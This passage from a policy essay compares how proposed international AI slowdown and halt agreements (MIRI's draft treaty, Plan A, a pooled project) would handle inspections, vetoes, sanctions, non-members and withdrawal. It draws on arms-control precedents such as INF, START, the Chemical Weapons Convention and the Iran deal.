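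The institute also thinks that China is behind in several critical areas and would gain most by slowing everyone else while it speeds up. Any country that is behind would have the same motive to cheat.

A more practical difficulty is that China took no part in INF or START and has no comparable history of opening its arsenal to American inspectors. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) expected the arsenal to stay off the agenda in Beijing in May, although American negotiators wanted to raise it. The two governments would have to develop a practice of inspection for AI that they don't yet have for nuclear weapons.

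### Can the accused block a finding?

Under MIRI's draft halt treaty, the United States or China could block a finding that it broke the treaty, an order to give up chips, or a call for sanctions. The consensus rule that lets either country block a challenge inspection on its territory also applies to findings, and the draft does not require a member to stand aside when the Executive Council discusses its own conduct. A third country accused of cheating has this protection only if the United States or China chooses to provide it, as Russia did for Syria.

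Scher and colleagues model the challenge inspections in MIRI's draft on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but reverse the default. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. MIRI's draft requires a decision to start an inspection. The convention's rule is better for this purpose, but it is of little use if no government wants to make an accusation, and members did not request a single challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

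The veto does less damage at declared sites, because much of the monitoring there requires no Council decision and both governments receive all the results. Washington could learn what the monitors had seen in China without Beijing's agreement, but would need that agreement for an official finding, which would matter mainly for persuading other countries to join in sanctions.

If the Council deadlocks, a member can still act alone, including by military attack as a last resort. But the Council's later review of the attack also needs consensus, so if the United States or China were the attacker, it could block a finding against itself. In a dispute between the two powers, the Council would resolve neither the original accusation nor the complaint about the response. The treaty would then restrain each power only as far as that power thought the other could punish it.

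The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a way around this problem. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could restore the sanctions by vetoing that vote, and none could use its veto to block them. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025 and the sanctions returned, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. A similar clause in an AI treaty could let a challenge inspection proceed unless both Council members opposed it. The accused party could still refuse to admit the inspectors, but it would then be openly breaking the treaty.

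An inspection agency modelled on the IAEA would be better at reaching a finding. The IAEA's Board has no vetoes, and in 2006 it voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, the chip-exporting countries would then apply the penalty, though the United States would be very unlikely to apply it to itself.

In Forethought's proposed joint project, the United States could decide by itself whether a member had broken the rules if that counted as an ordinary question, and could block a finding if it counted as a major one. The other founders would have to rely on their kill switches, which they could use without a vote. MSADS comes closest to removing an accused member's veto, because about 30% of the members, acting together, could turn off the chips.

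Plan A has no formal procedure for punishing violations. One of the plan's defenders, in a reply to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, calls the design "relatively structureless" and expects governments to handle disputes case by case. INF and START worked in roughly this way, so an agreement can work without a court. But a government that suspected cheating would need a response between complaining and destroying its rival's data centres. It could withhold the encrypted messages that the rival's chips need to keep running, and resume them once it had an explanation. The rival would probably do the same in return, so even this step could shut down much of both countries' AI.

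### Pressure on states that never joined

A US–Chinese agreement would not last long if everyone else could ignore it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next closest country might take a couple of years. A coalition therefore has limited time to bring in other countries, or to keep them from building frontier AI.

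MIRI would start with incentives. Members could use the coalition's data centres for approved purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Countries that stayed out could not buy advanced chips or the machines that make them, and members would ban imports of their AI services. Members would forbid their citizens to help with banned research abroad. A scientist who moved to a non-member to continue such work would risk arrest, and the coalition would pay for safer jobs so that fewer wanted to go.

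MIRI points out that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. If the two worked together, most governments would find it hard to refuse them. Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would object to its signing as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

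Denying chips to a country with a small stock could keep it far behind the frontier without making it obey the treaty. At the speed used earlier, 10,000 H100s would need about four years for a training run the size of Grok 4's. If chips last about five years, as one critic of Plan A assumed, many would be close to failing by the end. But the same chips would pass MIRI's legal limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days.

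Better algorithms would weaken this control. If they became three times as efficient each year for two years, the four-year run would take about five months. MIRI expects a state with few chips to need many years of research to overcome the coalition's advantage. That is reasonable if the state has to make the discoveries itself, but less reasonable if it can recruit people who already know them.

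Force is also more practical against a small state, but it can make monitoring worse. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998 for obstructing weapons inspectors. The inspectors left just before the bombing and did not return for almost four years. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA the following month. An attack on a country's known AI data centres could similarly leave the coalition unable to monitor any surviving chips.

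### Pressure on a nuclear-armed power

The coalition's best tools depend on the United States and China using them together. If either country violates the agreement, the coalition loses that country's market, companies and share of the chip supply. The remaining members could refuse to trade with the violator, but they would suffer too, and some would side with it.

Sanctions have a poor record of forcing large nuclear-armed states to give up something they value highly. Western governments imposed very heavy sanctions on Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and three years later it was still fighting. Sanctions made the war more expensive and could do the same to a forbidden AI project, but a government that expects the project to give it lasting dominance might accept the added expense.

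Denying China chips would come too late to prevent a large training run. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Half of these, working together, could finish a run on the scale of Grok 4's in about two weeks. To stop it, other states would have to disable the chips, and the danger that this would lead to war makes sabotage an unreliable deterrent.

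The most believable penalty is therefore the one in the INF case, where the other side stops complying as well. As Gan's figures showed, this deters only a government that fears an AI race and believes its rival would restart. The threat could also backfire, according to MIRI, because other states that have their own chips and aren't sure they can stop a violator may give up on the agreement and join the race.

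Over time, AI might make enforcement easier. *AI 2040* expects reliable lie detectors, so that an official who refused a test would look guilty. But *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, points out that AI-based enforcement would be weak at the start of the deal, when the parties trust each other least. Governments would have to rely on existing tools for the first years.

### The 50% estimate

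One of Plan A's authors estimates, in a supplement on how the deal might decline, a roughly 50% chance that an international slowdown would collapse or seriously decay within ten years. This is a personal forecast, and there has never been a comparable deal from which to calculate a failure rate. In Plan A's failure scenarios, the monitoring mostly works, but people ignore or misuse the results. Regulators defer to the companies they oversee, officials approve safety cases because they want to believe them, or a national leader decides to scale up AI and dares the world to stop him.

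Formal treaties often last longer than ten years. The INF Treaty lasted 31 and START I ran its full term of 15. But the forecast also counts serious decay as failure, and by that measure the Biological Weapons Convention failed from the start, even though it is still in force. Elections add to the risk. Any ten-year period includes at least two American presidential elections, and the United States has lawfully withdrawn from three major arms agreements since 2002, on missile defence, intermediate-range missiles and observation flights.

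A 50% chance of failure over ten years is about 6.7% a year if the risk stays constant. At that rate, an agreement would have a 75% chance of failing within 20 years and about 88% within 30. This matters most for MIRI's halt, which might have to last for decades. The yearly risk could fall as inspections became routine, or rise as chips and algorithms improved and getting ahead of rivals became more tempting.

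A government that signs because it is behind may also lose interest once it catches up. The reply to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* concedes that Plan A's argument for why China would want a deal would be much weaker if China closed the gap, although the United States might then want a deal more.

The colleague who put the risk from covert projects at about 20% thinks a breakdown of the deal is the larger danger because it is more likely. In this colleague's view, the world would fare slightly better after a breakdown than after a covert project overtook the deal, but not by enough to offset the higher probability of a breakdown.

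The same colleague's 95% chance of a great future applies only if governments carry out Plan A well for ten years. If half of all attempts break down, and a breakdown leaves the world with the 20% chance it would have had without any slowdown, Plan A's overall chance is 57.5%. The same calculation gives 35% for ten years of uniform compute limits, which the colleague rated at 50%. Plan A would still be ahead of that 35% if all its breakdowns led to disaster, but this result depends almost entirely on the 95% figure. If that figure were 70%, the two plans would be level in this worst case.

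### What each side would hold the next day

The danger of an exit depends on what the parties accumulated while the agreement lasted.

| Agreement | Chips available to a state that leaves | Knowledge it takes along | Main obstacle to racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected development | Its whole AI industry, already running | Its newest models and methods | Loss of new foreign chips |
| Halt (MIRI's draft) | Its declared stock, mostly running older models | Older methods, plus any secret progress | Slow cables and the duty to give up its chips |
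| Slowdown (Plan A) | An agreed reserve if the exposed sites are destroyed; a vastly larger stock if not | Nearly all methods, because companies publish them | Destruction of the exposed data centres |
| Pooled project | Large for a host country, small for most others | Whatever its scientists learned | Off-switches and divided keys to the models |

If a state leaves an inspected development agreement, little changes at first, because the parties were still competing to develop AI under the agreement. The main effect is that the others can no longer monitor what that state is doing.

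Under MIRI's halt, companies could still use their chips to run existing models. A government that left could start training once it had reconnected the chips with fast cables, which might take days or weeks. If production limits had kept the world's stock of chips small, the race would resume at roughly the speed it had when the halt began. Researchers on both sides would also be out of practice after years of other work.

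Plan A's larger stock would make a restart much faster. Forethought's Tom Davidson adds that during the 2030s, more and more companies and countries would have enough chips and software to start a dangerous intelligence explosion. By then, a new deal between the US and China might not be enough to stop the race.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI already was. Forethought argues that if an ordinary race was already 99% likely to end in extinction, making it a hundred times faster could hardly make things worse. But if the risk was 10%, and a shortage of chips would have prevented an intelligence explosion, the extra chips could create a new danger. People who are moderately worried about AI therefore have more reason to fear Plan A's collapse than people who expect disaster anyway.

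A host country could leave a pooled project with a data centre, while most other members would leave with experienced scientists and few chips. Those scientists would be valuable to a country that had hidden some chips or could buy them. Forethought's version permits private training runs of up to 10²⁷ FLOP, and a departing member with one million H100s could complete a run of that size about once a month.

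### Remedies for a dangerous exit

A notice period gives the other parties time to prepare if the departing state continues to obey the rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice, and MIRI's draft requires 12 months. If a state with one million H100s expelled its inspectors on the first day of a 12-month notice period, it could do about 25 training runs the size of Grok 4's before the period ended. A long notice period therefore helps only if monitoring continues throughout, and a state that expels the inspectors should lose the protection that notice provides.

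Giving notice of withdrawal can also start the race that the notice period is meant to delay. If the United States announced that it would leave in a year, China would have good reason to begin preparing that day, and American officials would expect it to.

MIRI's draft goes further by making the departing state give up its large clusters during the year, which Scher and colleagues say goes beyond any earlier withdrawal clause they could readily find. But the draft allows a country to leave only if extraordinary events have endangered its "supreme interests", and a government that believes this about AI is unlikely to destroy its own AI chips because a treaty requires it.

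The destruction is more likely to happen if it doesn't depend on the departing government. Scher and colleagues list three stronger options left out of their draft: switches that let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, chips that need several countries' continuing approval, and data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them. Each option has to be in place before any party wants to leave, and would give a state a reason to keep some unlocked chips in secret.

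Plan A's agreed reserves address a different fear, that of having no chips at all. Their size is hard to choose. If the reserves matched the scenario's world stock at the start of 2029, about 200 million H100-equivalents, China's 8% would be 16 million, enough to complete a training run on the scale of Grok 4's in less than a day. Reserves that large would keep both economies running but would not prevent a race. Much smaller reserves would slow the race but make both governments more reluctant to carry out the destruction.

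Plan A suggests filling part of the reserve with chips that have a safe model built permanently into the hardware. These chips could answer questions and do useful work but could not train new models. This would make the choice much easier, if engineers could make enough of them and both governments agreed on which models were safe.

All these remedies need a definite moment of exit, and an agreement that decays gradually may not have one. A government might admit inspectors a week late, then a month late, while the other side grants its own companies a few more exceptions. Neither side gives notice of withdrawal, and neither breach seems serious enough to justify destroying a data centre. Chips that need regular approval would help, because each government would have to decide every few weeks whether the other's conduct was still good enough to renew the approval.
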